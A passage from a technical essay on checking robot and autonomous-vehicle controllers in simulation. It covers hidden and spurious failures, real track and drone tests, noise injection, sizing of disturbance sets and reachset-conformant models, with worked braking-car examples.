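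The learned simulators also failed an easier test. Singh gave them the robot's true motion up to the last moments before a fall, so that no earlier error could affect their predictions. They predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

The recording's narrow range of commands is another possible explanation, besides the missing falls. The recording covers just 21 stretches of walking at a constant commanded velocity, and only 12.8% of the commands used in policy training were close to one of them. The failed policies' states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the released policy.

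Training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, so policies tend to move toward behaviour for which the simulator is too optimistic. If the simulator wrongly predicts that some odd gait is stable, training will often find that gait and settle on it. Dann and colleagues call this simulator exploitation. The model errors that affect a policy designed in simulation are therefore not random, and the overly optimistic ones that training favours are those that produce hidden failures. To counter this, Dann and colleagues propose training a simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most, but finding that difference also requires data from the real system.

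A simulator trained without examples of falls can predict too many falls as well as too few. Singh trained another simulator on the same recording, with five prediction outputs instead of one. It predicted a fall in every episode by about the 17th step, although one of the two policies trained in it stood still in the physics engine and never fell.

A larger and more varied set of data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in MuJoCo, including runs of poor policies, heavy noise and random motion, and trained a new simulator on them. The released policy fell in 15.5% of episodes in this simulator, against about 1% in MuJoCo, so most of the falls were spurious. Training the simulator for twice as long lowered its prediction error at 1, 8 and 100 steps but raised the share of episodes with falls to 26.6%. Singh traces part of this result to two mistakes in the training setup.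 Even so, it shows that a simulator's average prediction error can improve while its predictions of failure get worse. A more direct check is to take a policy whose real behaviour is already known, run it in the simulator and compare the results.

Singh is an independent researcher who studied one robot with one gait, and nobody else has yet reproduced the audit.

### How often simulated verdicts held in reality

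Measuring hidden and spurious failures requires running the same scenarios in simulation and on the real machine. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a self-driving car on a closed test track in California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, driving software from January 2019, so the figures do not describe present-day vehicles or simulators. The comparison is still useful because it includes scenarios that the simulator predicted to be safe.

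The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and walked on. On the track, a motor-driven platform pulled a pedestrian dummy. Each scenario had three variables: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead could be just over 0.4 m from the bumper in a run that counted as safe.

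Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 scenarios in a detailed digital copy of the track, and 2% of them were unsafe. From these they chose seven scenarios for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were close to failing scenarios, and two had passed and were among other safe ones. They made 23 real runs. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to make around 25 runs.

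Five of the eight real runs of scenarios predicted to fail were unsafe. In one of them, the car hit the dummy after its software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Of the 15 real runs of scenarios predicted to be safe, 14 were safe and one was a hidden failure. In that scenario, the simulated car had stayed 5.85 m away from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 m because its planning software kept switching between giving way and going ahead.

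The simulated distance would not have singled out this scenario as risky, because it passed in simulation by 3.35 m, a wider margin than that of one of the two scenarios the team had classed as robustly safe. Its closeness to scenarios that failed did mark it out. The case shows that a comfortable simulated margin can be misleading, but one hidden failure is too few to tell whether closeness to failed scenarios is a better guide than margin in general.

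The same scenario passed in its other two real runs, with distances of 6.36 m and 5.73 m. Another scenario gave distances from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. Some of this variation came from the test equipment. A person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, so the real scenario never quite matched the simulated one. A hidden failure may therefore come partly from this mismatch, which improving the simulator's dynamics would not fix.

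Fremont and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. For four runs with accurate position records, they worked out what the dummy had actually done and simulated that instead. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units at their worst point, where one unit is a metre of distance or a second of delay. Repeated simulations of the same scenario differed by only 1 to 4 units. A known upper limit on the difference between real and simulated paths would let engineers transfer a simulated safety guarantee to the real car, much as E does above. But the predicted-safe scenarios had margins of only 1.6 to 3.5 m, so differences of 5 to 11 units ruled out such a guarantee. The four runs did not include the hidden failure, so its cause remains partly uncertain.

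In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a search-and-rescue drone by fuzzing, which means running a system on many varied and sometimes awkward inputs. They looked for moments when the drone handled a change of flight mode wrongly, for example when a human pilot tried to take control during take-off. Of 11,160 simulated tests, 77 ended in failure. After they grouped similar cases and removed false alarms, eight distinct failures remained.

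They tried to reproduce six of these with a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred again. In one, the drone switched rapidly back and forth between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot saved it. The two that did not recur both involved geofences, virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross. After crossing the boundary, the simulated drone ignored the pilot's command or responded late, while the real drone obeyed at once. Chambers and colleagues blame an inaccurate geofence model. They did not test the remaining two failures in the field because they could not control satellite reception there and because one test could have caused a crash.

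Together, the two studies give the following counts. The car's are single runs, and the drone's are distinct failures:

| Study and simulated verdict | Unsafe in reality | Safe in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, predicted failure | 5 | 3 |
| Fremont and colleagues, predicted safe | 1 | 14 |
| Chambers and colleagues, predicted failure | 4 | 2 |
| Chambers and colleagues, predicted safe | not tested | not tested |

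In both studies, roughly two thirds of the predicted failures were real, but the samples are so small that the true share could be very different. If the eight car runs were independent, five failures would be consistent with any rate from about 24% to 91%. But they were repeated runs of only two scenarios, so the estimate is even less certain.

### Why tests of predicted failures miss hidden ones

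A validator with few real runs will tend to use them on scenarios that failed in simulation, because those runs are the most likely to produce a failure that engineers can study and repair. The drone tests had this purpose, and they succeeded. The drone's developers had found only one of the failures these tests exposed, despite 18 months of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

Such runs also measure spurious failures directly. If the simulator predicts a failure and the real machine passes, the run counts as a spurious failure, and the share of such runs estimates how often the simulator raises a false alarm. (One pass is weak evidence when results vary. One of the two failing car scenarios passed in two of its four real runs.)

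But none of these runs can be a hidden failure, because a hidden failure is a scenario that passed in simulation. A team could confirm every predicted failure on the real machine and still not know how many others the simulator had missed. The result of four out of six therefore helps us judge how far to trust the drone simulator when it predicts a failure, but not how far to trust the thousands of simulated tests that passed.

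Even a low rate of hidden failures can add up to many, because the region that passes in simulation is usually much larger than the region that fails. In the car study, about 26 of the 1,294 simulated scenarios failed and 1,268 passed. On the track, 93.3% of the runs predicted to be safe were safe. If the track rates applied to all the simulated scenarios, about 16 of the 26 predicted failures would be real, and about 85 of the scenarios that passed would fail. Hidden failures would then outnumber correctly predicted ones by about five to one.

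This is an illustration, not an estimate, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose most of their predicted-safe scenarios from near failures. All five runs of the two robustly safe scenarios passed, but one came within 0.3 m of the safety limit, and five passes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 45%.

An unbiased count of hidden failures requires real runs of scenarios drawn at random from those that passed in simulation. Parashar and colleagues drew their final test scenarios at random from the whole range, so hidden failures could appear, and a predictor based on simulation alone missed most of the real failures in those tests. But random runs are an inefficient way to find hidden failures. If 1% of the scenarios that pass in simulation fail in reality, 20 random runs have only an 18% chance of including even one.

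## Adding noise to the simulator across a disturbance set

Before the real runs begin, Parashar and colleagues rerun each scenario in the simulator with random disturbances to look for some hidden failures. A scenario that passes without them but fails when the motion is slightly irregular may also fail on the real machine.

Roboticists have added noise to simulators since the 1990s, mostly to design controllers that keep working outside the simulator. Noise chosen for that purpose may be unsuitable for finding the scenarios in which a finished controller will fail.

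### Noise as a design tool

In 1992, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey suggested adding more noise to a simulator than the real robot shows, to blur the simulator's errors. A controller that could cope with this "envelope of noise" might cope better with reality. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the idea in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors.

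They used a genetic algorithm, which favours the controllers that score best and makes randomly altered copies of them. It produced small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. The whole process took place in a simulator based on measurements of the real robot. The simulator had either no noise, as much noise as they had measured on the robot, or twice that much. They made five runs for each task and noise level, 30 in all, and loaded the resulting controllers onto the real robot. They then gave each one a mark out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The average marks were:

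| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Driving towards a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the closest match on both tasks, and doubling it made the match worse. Jakobi and colleagues called the support for the envelope-of-noise idea inconclusive. The marks were also subjective, and each average covers only five controllers.

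Some controllers came to depend on the simulator's unrealistic noise level. One controller from the noise-free simulator circled the arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it strayed from this route and hit objects on its blind side.

A light-seeking controller from the double-noise simulator had the opposite problem. When it faced the lamp squarely, both light sensors read slightly too low for the network to respond, and only the simulator's excess noise raised the readings often enough to drive it forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the rear wall. Noise can therefore make a simulated system pass where the quieter real system fails. A rerun without noise would probably have exposed this flaw, so a validator has good reason to keep the noise-free search alongside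 the noisy one.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a controller could evolve to use the extra noise because it was present in every trial. He proposed changing the simulator between trials as well as adding realistic noise during them. Each trial would then simulate a slightly different robot, and only a controller that worked on all of them would score well. Anything the simulator did not model properly should vary so much that no controller could rely on it. He hypothesized that a controller that succeeds reliably in such a simulator will also work in reality, however inaccurate the simulator is.

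He tested this with a crude simulator of a T-shaped maze. The Khepera had to remember which side a light had been on and turn that way at the junction. In each simulated trial, the wheel speeds had a constant random error of up to 1 cm/s, so the robot curved when it should have gone straight. The range of the infrared sensors also changed from trial to trial, and every reading had fresh noise added. One of the evolved controllers then completed all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

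Later work found that noise during an episode can be enough for training. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared several training methods on three tasks with a real robot arm. One method applied zero-mean random forces at every time step and left the simulator's parameters unchanged. Another, called domain randomisation, drew new values for properties such as mass and friction at the start of each episode. The random forces worked at least as well and were easier to set up, with 7 to 13 ranges to choose instead of 31 to 67 parameters.

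All three studies used noise in developing the controller. A controller that learns to correct random pushes may also correct a steady error it has not encountered before, so the noise does not have to resemble the real error. A validator, however, tests a finished controller, so noise helps only if it makes the simulated system fail in the same scenarios as the real one. None of the three studies tested whether it does.

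### Building Z_noise and Z_risk

Parashar and colleagues add the disturbances to the simulator's equations as follows:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(y_t, z)) + ε₁

y_t = C x_t + ε₂

The matrix C selects the parts of the state that the sensors measure. The term ε₁ disturbs the motion, while ε₂ adds a small error only to the measurements the policy acts on. Both terms are drawn from Gaussian distributions with mean zero and variances σ₁ and σ₂, so a noise level of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1.

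The procedure then has five steps:

1. Choose a lower and an upper limit for each of σ₁ and σ₂. Together, the limits define a rectangle B, which is the disturbance set.
2. Select pairs of noise levels (σ₁, σ₂) from B.
3. Rerun every scenario at each pair of levels and compute its risk.
4. Collect the scenarios that fail because of the noise in a set called Z_noise.
5. Combine Z_noise with Z_fail(f), the failures of the noise-free model, to obtain Z_risk = Z_noise ∪ Z_fail(f).

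With ten values for each of σ₁ and σ₂, there are 100 pairs, so running every pair on the grid of 900 scenarios takes 90,000 simulated runs. That is practical for a fast simulator but not for one that needs 47 seconds per run, such as the truck simulator described earlier.

This form of noise has two weaknesses. Every component of the state receives the same variance, whatever its unit. If a car's state contains its position in metres and its heading in radians, a variance of 0.01 moves the car by about 10 cm and turns it by almost 6 degrees per step. The noise also changes the state directly, so it can put objects in impossible positions, such as a block partly inside the tool that pushes it. Valassakis and colleagues avoid this by applying random forces and letting the physics engine compute the resulting motion.

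Parashar and colleagues state that Z_noise contains at least one failure of the real system. The procedure does not guarantee this, and whether it is true depends on what counts as failing because of the noise.

### Some noise levels or every noise level

Their formal definition is

Z_noise = { z : R(z, X(z; σ₁, σ₂)) > R_th for all (σ₁, σ₂) in B except (0, 0) },

where X(z; σ₁, σ₂) is the simulated rollout at those noise levels. Read literally, the definition includes a scenario only if it fails at every non-zero noise level in B. The accompanying text agrees, since it describes scenarios with a failure "across all disturbances". But Parashar and colleagues also describe Z_risk as capturing all the failures that the model can reveal. That description fits a looser rule, under which failure at a single level is enough.

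They do not discuss the difference between these rules, but the braking car shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the validator knows only that the car's deceleration is constant and lies somewhere between 6 and 10 m/s². At speed v, the car needs more than 30 m to stop if its deceleration is below v²/60. The hidden failures, as before, are the speeds from 19.0 to 21.9 m/s. If every deceleration in the range is equally likely, four possible rules give these results:

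| A speed counts as a failure if the car fails for | Speeds marked | Hidden failures found |
|---|---|---|
| some deceleration in the range | above 19.0 m/s | all |
| at least 10% of the range | above 19.6 m/s | most |
| at least half of the range | above 21.9 m/s | none |
| every deceleration in the range | above 24.5 m/s | none |

Under the "every" rule, a speed counts only if the car would fail even with better brakes than the simulator assumes. These speeds are all already in Z_fail(f), which starts at 21.9 m/s, so the noise search adds nothing to Z_risk.

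The braking example varies a constant deceleration, whereas B contains levels of random noise. A point in B gives the size of the random disturbances, not their direction, so no point in B represents brakes that are always 2 m/s² weaker than the simulator assumes. The "every" rule should still add little, because B included very small noise levels in both robot experiments. The lowest level of motion noise for the racing car was 0.0001, or a standard deviation of 0.01. A run with so little noise is usually almost identical to the noise-free run, so a scenario that passes without noise will usually pass at the lowest level too. One pass is enough to exclude it from Z_noise.

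The exceptions are scenarios in which a tiny disturbance has a large effect. For example, a pencil balanced perfectly on its tip stays upright in a noise-free simulator but falls at any noise level above zero, given enough time. The T-block task may contain similar cases because its contacts are sensitive. Parashar and colleagues do not report separately how many scenarios noise added to Z_fail(f), so we cannot tell from their results how often this happened.

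Under the "some" rule, by contrast, the result depends as much on the number of runs as on the system. A Gaussian distribution has no upper limit, so almost any scenario will eventually fail if the validator repeats a noisy run often enough. If a scenario fails in 5% of runs at each of ten noise levels, it has a 40% chance of failing at least once with one run per level, and a 99.4% chance with ten runs per level. Its chance of failing at all ten levels, with one run at each, is about one in ten trillion.

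A rule based on probability avoids both problems. The validator chooses a minimum failure probability p, such as 5%, and defines

Z_p = { z : the probability that R exceeds R_th is at least p for some (σ₁, σ₂) in B }.

More runs then make the result more accurate without steadily enlarging the set, but each probability takes many runs to estimate. If the true failure probability is 5%, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Doing 100 runs for every combination of 900 scenarios and 100 pairs of noise levels would require nine million simulations.

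### Random noise against a steady error

Even a good rule cannot make zero-mean noise behave like a steady error. Suppose the braking simulator updates the car's motion ten times per second and adds independent noise to the deceleration at each step. From 21.9 m/s, the car takes about 2.7 seconds to stop, or 27 steps. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 m/s², which equals the simulator's steady error, since the real car's deceleration is exactly 2 m/s² lower than the simulated one.

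However, the noise weakens the brakes at some steps and strengthens them at others. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single error. Over 27 steps, this is 2/√27, or about 0.4 m/s². Even a run whose average is two standard deviations below the mean decelerates at about 7.2 m/s², and at that rate the car fails only above 20.8 m/s. The speeds from 19.0 to 20.8 m/s, more than half of the hidden band, therefore remain hidden. At 20 m/s, where the real car fails every time, roughly one noisy run in a thousand fails.

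The validator could increase the noise until a two-standard-deviation run averages 6 m/s², the real deceleration. That would take a standard deviation of about 5.2 m/s² at each step. Even with its brakes fully applied, the simulated car would then speed up in about one step in sixteen.

The effect of the noise also depends on how often the simulator updates. At 100 updates per second, the same stop takes about 274 steps, and noise of 2 m/s² averages out to 0.12 m/s². A noise level that suits one simulator may therefore be much too weak in one with shorter steps, unless the validator adjusts it.

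Independent noise can cancel out across sensors as well as over time. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, recorded two light sensors an inch apart, each with its own circuit board and battery. With the overhead lights off, their readings had a correlation of 98%. Averaging two sensors with independent errors reduces the standard deviation by 29%, but at a correlation of 98% the reduction is only about 0.5%. A simulator with independent noise therefore exaggerates how much a second sensor helps.

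Meeden also trained robot controllers in simulators, some with 5% independent noise and others with 3% shared noise plus 2% independent noise. After further training on the real robot, the controllers that began with partly shared noise scored 0.795 on average, against 0.763 for the others. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference before the further training was not. With 10% noise, the two groups performed similarly.

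### Disturbances that persist

A simulator can represent a steady error directly by drawing an offset at the start of a run and keeping it until the end. Jakobi's constant wheel-speed errors worked this way. He did the same for a robot whose camera looked into a slightly misaligned mirror, adding a random vertical angle of 1 to 8 degrees that stayed fixed throughout each trial.

Researchers who train robots now often combine persistent offsets with changing noise. *HiLo* (2025), on training a humanoid robot to walk, applies a new random torque to each joint at every simulation step, plus an offset drawn once per episode. The offset represents errors such as a wrong joint position or an unexpected load. *InsertAnything* (2026), on fitting parts into holes, gives the hole's position a constant error with a standard deviation of 1 mm in each direction, plus noise of 0.5 or 1 mm that changes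 during the episode. Averaging 100 readings would reduce independent noise of 0.5 mm to 0.05 mm but would not reduce the constant error.

Varying the simulator's parameters also produces errors that persist. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes 95 randomised parameters for an arm that pushes a puck, including masses, friction and the height of the table. Most stay fixed for the whole episode. In the braking example, the validator could draw one deceleration between 6 and 10 m/s² for each run. At 20 m/s, one run in six would then fail, instead of about one in a thousand with independent noise. But this covers only errors in quantities the simulator contains, not missing effects such as the brake delay described earlier.

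Worst-case disturbances cover more kinds of error. The validator sets a limit on the disturbance at each step and searches for the most harmful sequence within that limit. If the limit for the braking car is 2 m/s², the worst sequence weakens the brakes by 2 m/s² at every step. The simulated car then brakes exactly like the real one, and the search finds the whole hidden band.

A complete search over the disturbance set also cannot miss a real failure if, as in the earlier derivation, the model's next state g(x) never differs from the real one by more than d. At each step of a real run, the next state is then g(x) plus some error no larger than d. Because the search allows every disturbance up to d, it includes the sequence of errors that turns the simulated run into the real one. Random noise could in principle produce the same sequence, but the chance of drawing anything close to it can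 be negligible.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the worst sequence may never occur in reality, and the search may then mark many safe scenarios as failures. The search also has to cover a whole sequence of disturbances, which is the large search problem that adaptive stress testing was designed for.

A validator who uses adaptive stress testing has to choose the probability model carefully, because the method favours disturbances that are likely under that model. If the model treats the braking errors as independent, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s², then 27 consecutive errors of −2 m/s² have only about one millionth of the probability density of a run without errors. This would steer the search away from the sequence that describes the real car. Under a model with a constant offset, the same error would be only one standard deviation from the mean.

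### Failures for a different reason

A scenario may fail under noise for reasons unrelated to the real machine's error. Some of the real T-block failures occurred because the arm, which the simulator leaves out, could not reach far enough. Noise in the simulator jostles the block, which makes failure more likely from starting positions that require delicate pushing, but not from positions near the edge of the arm's reach unless they also require delicate pushing.

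The racing car has a similar problem because its simulator omits tyre slip, which grows with speed, while noise of a fixed size disturbs a slow car as much as a fast one. If the noise makes a slow run fail, the failure may show only that large random jolts spoil the car's tracking. A fast run that fails because of the noise may match the real result even though the simulated car never slipped.

The best argument for noise injection is that it tests for fragility. Scenarios that pass by a small margin, or in which small errors grow quickly, tend to fail first as the noise increases. Many kinds of real error will make these scenarios fail too, so a validator can find some hidden failures without knowing what the simulator gets wrong. In the braking example, noise first causes failures at speeds just below 21.9 m/s, which are unsafe in reality. The argument does not hold when the real error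 is large in a scenario that is robust in simulation, such as when an arm reaches the limit of its workspace halfway through an easy push.

### How Z_risk affects the real runs

These questions about Z_noise affect how the validator uses the test budget, because the first real runs all come from outside Z_risk. For the later runs, Parashar and colleagues choose scenarios that the predictor predicts to be safe, and the predictor's training data include simulated results from inside Z_risk.

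If Z_risk is too small, the validator uses more real runs than necessary. Suppose the car's possible speeds range from 10 to 30 m/s, and the noise search adds nothing to Z_fail(f). The first real runs then come from speeds between 10 and 21.9 m/s, and a quarter of that range consists of hidden failures. If the validator spreads ten runs evenly over it, two or three will end in failure. These runs reveal the hidden band, but a better choice of simulated disturbances could have provided the same information without them.

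If Z_risk is too large, false alarms can go uncorrected. Suppose the noise search marks every speed above 15.5 m/s as a failure, although the real car is safe up to 19.0 m/s. None of the first real runs will fall between those speeds, and the predictor will learn from the simulated results that this range is dangerous. Later runs will then tend to avoid it too. An operator who relies on the predictor may needlessly limit the car to 15.5 m/s.

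A real run may therefore be most informative in the part of Z_risk that only the noise added. A failure there would confirm a hidden failure that the noise search predicted, and a pass would suggest a false alarm. Parashar and colleagues do not reserve any of the budget for such runs. Their final 20 random test runs can fall inside Z_risk, but they happen after the predictor is finished and only measure its accuracy.

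## How large the disturbance set should be

The larger the disturbance set, the more scenarios fail in the noisy simulator. A set that is too small won't reveal the hidden failures, but one that is too large makes almost every scenario fail, including many in which the real machine is safe.

Suppose the braking car's speed is between 10 and 30 m/s, and the validator lets the simulated deceleration differ from 8 m/s² by up to w. The validator marks a speed as risky if the car fails at that speed for at least one of the allowed decelerations. The real deceleration is 6 m/s², so the real car fails above 19.0 m/s.

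| Largest error allowed, w (m/s²) | Speeds marked (m/s) | Hidden failures missed | Safe speeds marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 21.2 | 19.0 to 21.2 | none |
| 2 | above 19.0 | none | none |
| 4 | above 15.5 | none | 15.5 to 19.0 |
| 6 | above 11.0 | none | 11.0 to 19.0 |

With w = 6, the search marks 95% of the speed range, although the real car fails in only 55% of it. The method of Parashar and colleagues takes all its first real runs from outside the marked region, so it would have almost nowhere to place them. The best value here is 2, which is the simulator's error, but the validator does not know that error. A validator can choose the size by judgement, take it from a safety requirement or measure it.

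### Limits set by judgement

Parashar and colleagues have an expert on the machine choose the lowest and highest noise levels before the first real run. This uses none of the test budget, and the expert can allow for conditions that nobody has recorded, such as a wet road. But if the disturbance set is too small, the search finds few failures, and testers can't tell from that result whether the machine is safe or the set is too small.

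Such guesses can easily be too low. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, discuss a technique in which engineers state how large the errors can be, then look for model parameters that agree with every measurement to within that limit. They report that in earlier work on real robot arms, researchers often found no such parameters and had to raise the limit by hand. Those researchers also discarded some measurements as outliers, which a validator should hesitate to do because a rare, large error may be what causes a failure.

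A validator who chooses the set by judgement can still check it against real runs. If the error in even one run lies outside the set, the set is too small.

### An upper bound from a safety requirement

Warner and colleagues chose deliberately large noise for their tests of a commercial truck's driving software. Three of the nine authors work for Torc Robotics, which also helped to fund the study. In the cut-in scenario described earlier, the errors in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position are Gaussian with mean zero. Their standard deviations grow with the distance to that vehicle:

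σ_x = 0.02x + 1 along the road

σ_y = 0.00625y + 0.2 across it

If distances are in metres, the measured position of a vehicle 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side has a standard deviation of 2 m in the forward direction and 0.225 m sideways. In about one reading in twenty, the vehicle appears more than 4 m too near or too far.

Warner and colleagues treat these formulas as an upper bound on the errors that a safety requirement would permit, without claiming that they describe any real sensor. They argue that this avoids the need to measure real sensor noise, which is expensive to do and varies with the hardware. They also argue that it makes the results apply to any sensor that meets the requirement, because a sensor with smaller errors should leave the truck at least as safe as it was in the simulation.

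The 2,000 collision-free random runs mentioned earlier used noise of this size. The collision probability in that scenario under that noise is therefore below about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for how drivers follow traffic, collided in 40.1% of its runs. Whether a disturbance set is large thus depends on the system under test as well as the noise.

Under the same noise model, adaptive stress testing made the commercial truck collide in almost every run. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in distance by 5 m in either direction, the adversary they had already trained caused a collision in all 200 runs. Replaying typical error sequences extracted from 300 of its collisions also caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Diffusion-based sampling produced few collisions, but also ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds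 of colliding.

The high rate for adaptive stress testing is weak evidence that the truck is dangerous, because the adversary may choose very improbable errors. A Gaussian distribution has no upper limit, so the "upper bound" restricts the typical error and not the largest one. With such a disturbance set, an adversary can cause a collision almost every time, so the validator has to consider how probable each failure is.

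The defence of the bound also assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones. This is usually reasonable, although the light-seeking robot described earlier worked only when the simulator had too much noise. More seriously, the bound limits the size of the errors but not their pattern over time. The formulas include no correlation between errors from one step to the next, but Warner and colleagues found that a collision required errors with a leftward bias.

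A slightly misaligned camera could produce such a bias. Suppose the misalignment shifts every reading 0.2 m to the left when the other vehicle is 4 m to the side. Each shift is smaller than one standard deviation, so the camera appears to meet the requirement. But independent noise rarely produces a steady error, as the braking example showed. The chance that it would shift 20 successive readings at least 0.2 m to the left is less than one in 100 trillion.

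The bound also covers only the perceived position of one vehicle. It does not account for weak brakes or a vehicle the sensors miss entirely. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.

### Reachset conformance

A validator can use real runs to measure the disturbance set instead of assuming it. The set should be large enough that the model's predictions enclose the real machine's behavior.

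Let W be the set of disturbance values that the model may use at each step. (The set B in the previous section contained noise levels instead.) A test case m consists of a starting state and a sequence of control inputs. Let Y_k^sim(m) be all the outputs that the model can reach at step k with disturbances from W, and Y_k^real(m) all the outputs that the real system can produce at that step. The model is reachset-conformant if

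Y_k^real(m) ⊆ Y_k^sim(m) for every step k and every test case m.

A safety proof then carries over from the model to the real system. If no output in Y_k^sim(m) is unsafe at any step, no real output is unsafe either, because the set contains every output of the real system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes conformance as both necessary and sufficient for this transfer. If the real system could reach an output outside the model's set, an engineer could declare that output unsafe, and the model would wrongly pass the test.

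A failure found in the model may be spurious, because the model's output set may be larger than the real system's. A very large disturbance set W would make almost any model conformant but useless, so the task is to find the smallest W that still encloses the measurements.

### Finding the smallest set

For a linear model, this is a standard optimisation problem. Suppose that

x_{k+1} = A x_k + D u_k + w_k and y_k = C x_k,

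where A, D and C are known matrices and w_k is a disturbance from W. Let ȳ_k be the model's prediction without disturbances. Then

y_k − ȳ_k = C w_{k−1} + C A w_{k−2} + … + C A^{k−1} w_0.

The right-hand side contains neither the starting state nor the control inputs, so Liu and colleagues subtract the prediction from each measured run and pool the deviations at step k across all runs.

The engineer then fixes the shape of W by choosing a set of directions g_1, …, g_p, and leaves the centre c and the lengths α_1, …, α_p to be found:

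W = { c + λ_1 α_1 g_1 + … + λ_p α_p g_p, with every λ_i between −1 and 1 }.

Such a set is called a zonotope. In one dimension it is an interval, and in two it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. The width of the model's reachable sets is a weighted sum of the lengths α_i, and the condition that these sets contain every measurement is also linear. Minimising the width is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve even with many variables.

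Lützow and Althoff extended this approach to nonlinear models by linearizing them around each recorded run. Their method allows disturbances inside the equations, for example in a friction coefficient, as well as disturbances added at the end. It can also estimate unknown parameters or build the whole model from data. But for nonlinear models, the linear program keeps the centre of W fixed, so the engineer has to correct any steady bias in the model separately.

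*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) adapts the linear program to two stricter conditions. Trace conformance requires a single sequence of disturbances to reproduce the outputs of an entire real run. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the internal states too, so it needs measurements of them. Simulation conformance is close to the one-step error limit d used earlier, except that engineers estimate the limit from data.

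The difference between reachset and trace conformance matters for finding failures with a simulator. Reachset conformance checks each time step separately, so the model may need one disturbance sequence to match the real output at step 1 and an incompatible one to match it at step 2. In that case, no single simulated run matches the whole real run. In tests on a simulated pendulum with 200 training runs, the reachset-conformant models enclosed 99% of new runs step by step but reproduced none of them in full. The trace-conformant models reproduced 98%, with reachable sets of nearly the same size. The risk functions of Parashar and colleagues depend on whole rollouts, so a search that uses them would need trace conformance.

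### Sizing the set for the braking car

Now suppose the real car's deceleration varies slightly from stop to stop. The validator measures four stops and finds 6.1, 6.4, 5.9 and 6.6 m/s². The simulator uses 8, so the errors are −1.9, −1.6, −2.1 and −1.4.

The deceleration is constant within each stop, so the linear program reduces to one condition per stop. It looks for the smallest half-width α for which every error e satisfies

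c − α ≤ e ≤ c + α.

If c is free, the answer is c = −1.75 and α = 0.35, which gives the interval from −2.1 to −1.4. If the validator requires an interval centred on zero, α must be 2.1 and the interval runs from −2.1 to 2.1, which is six times as wide.

Alternatively, the validator can first correct the model by setting the simulator's deceleration to the measured average, 6.25 m/s². The errors then become −0.15, 0.15, −0.35 and 0.35, so a symmetric interval of ±0.35 is enough.

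The table shows how each interval classifies the car's speeds. A speed is undecided if a car braking from it stops in time for some decelerations in the set but not for others.

| Modelled deceleration and errors (m/s²) | Decelerations covered (m/s²) | Undecided speeds (m/s) | Car always fails (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, with errors from −2.1 to −1.4 | 5.9 to 6.6 | 18.8 to 19.9 | above 19.9 |
| 8, with errors from −2.1 to 2.1 | 5.9 to 10.1 | 18.8 to 24.6 | above 24.6 |
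| 6.25, with errors from −0.35 to 0.35 | 5.9 to 6.6 | 18.8 to 19.9 | above 19.9 |

All three sets give the same lowest risky speed, because stronger brakes never cause a failure in this test. But the wide interval leaves a 5.8 m/s range of speeds undecided, compared with 1.1 m/s for the narrow ones. The wide interval also includes braking at 10.1 m/s², although the car never braked nearly that hard. It would therefore raise false alarms in a test where braking too hard counts as a failure, for example because a vehicle behind might hit the car.

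### A brake on a test bench

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies reachset conformance to a real car brake. The model predicts the hydraulic pressure and the braking torque. The researchers recorded eight runs on a test bench, each from the equivalent of 100 km/h with a commanded pressure of 54 bar. The runs differed in temperature and in the condition of the brake disk, which was dry, wet or corroded.

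They fitted six model parameters to six of the runs. They then used a linear program to find an interval around each parameter, so that the model's reachable sets would contain all six runs without being wider than necessary. Three of the intervals had zero width. The others, for the build-up of pressure, the measured pressure and the measured torque, had half-widths of 1.30, 0.63 and 0.27 in the units of the model. The reachable sets also contained the two runs they had held back.

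The team next doubled a gain in the pressure controller and recorded a ninth run. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the pressure rose faster than the old set allowed, so part of the run lay outside the predictions. Updating the set with this run raised the half-widths to 1.71 for pressure build-up and 0.73 for torque.

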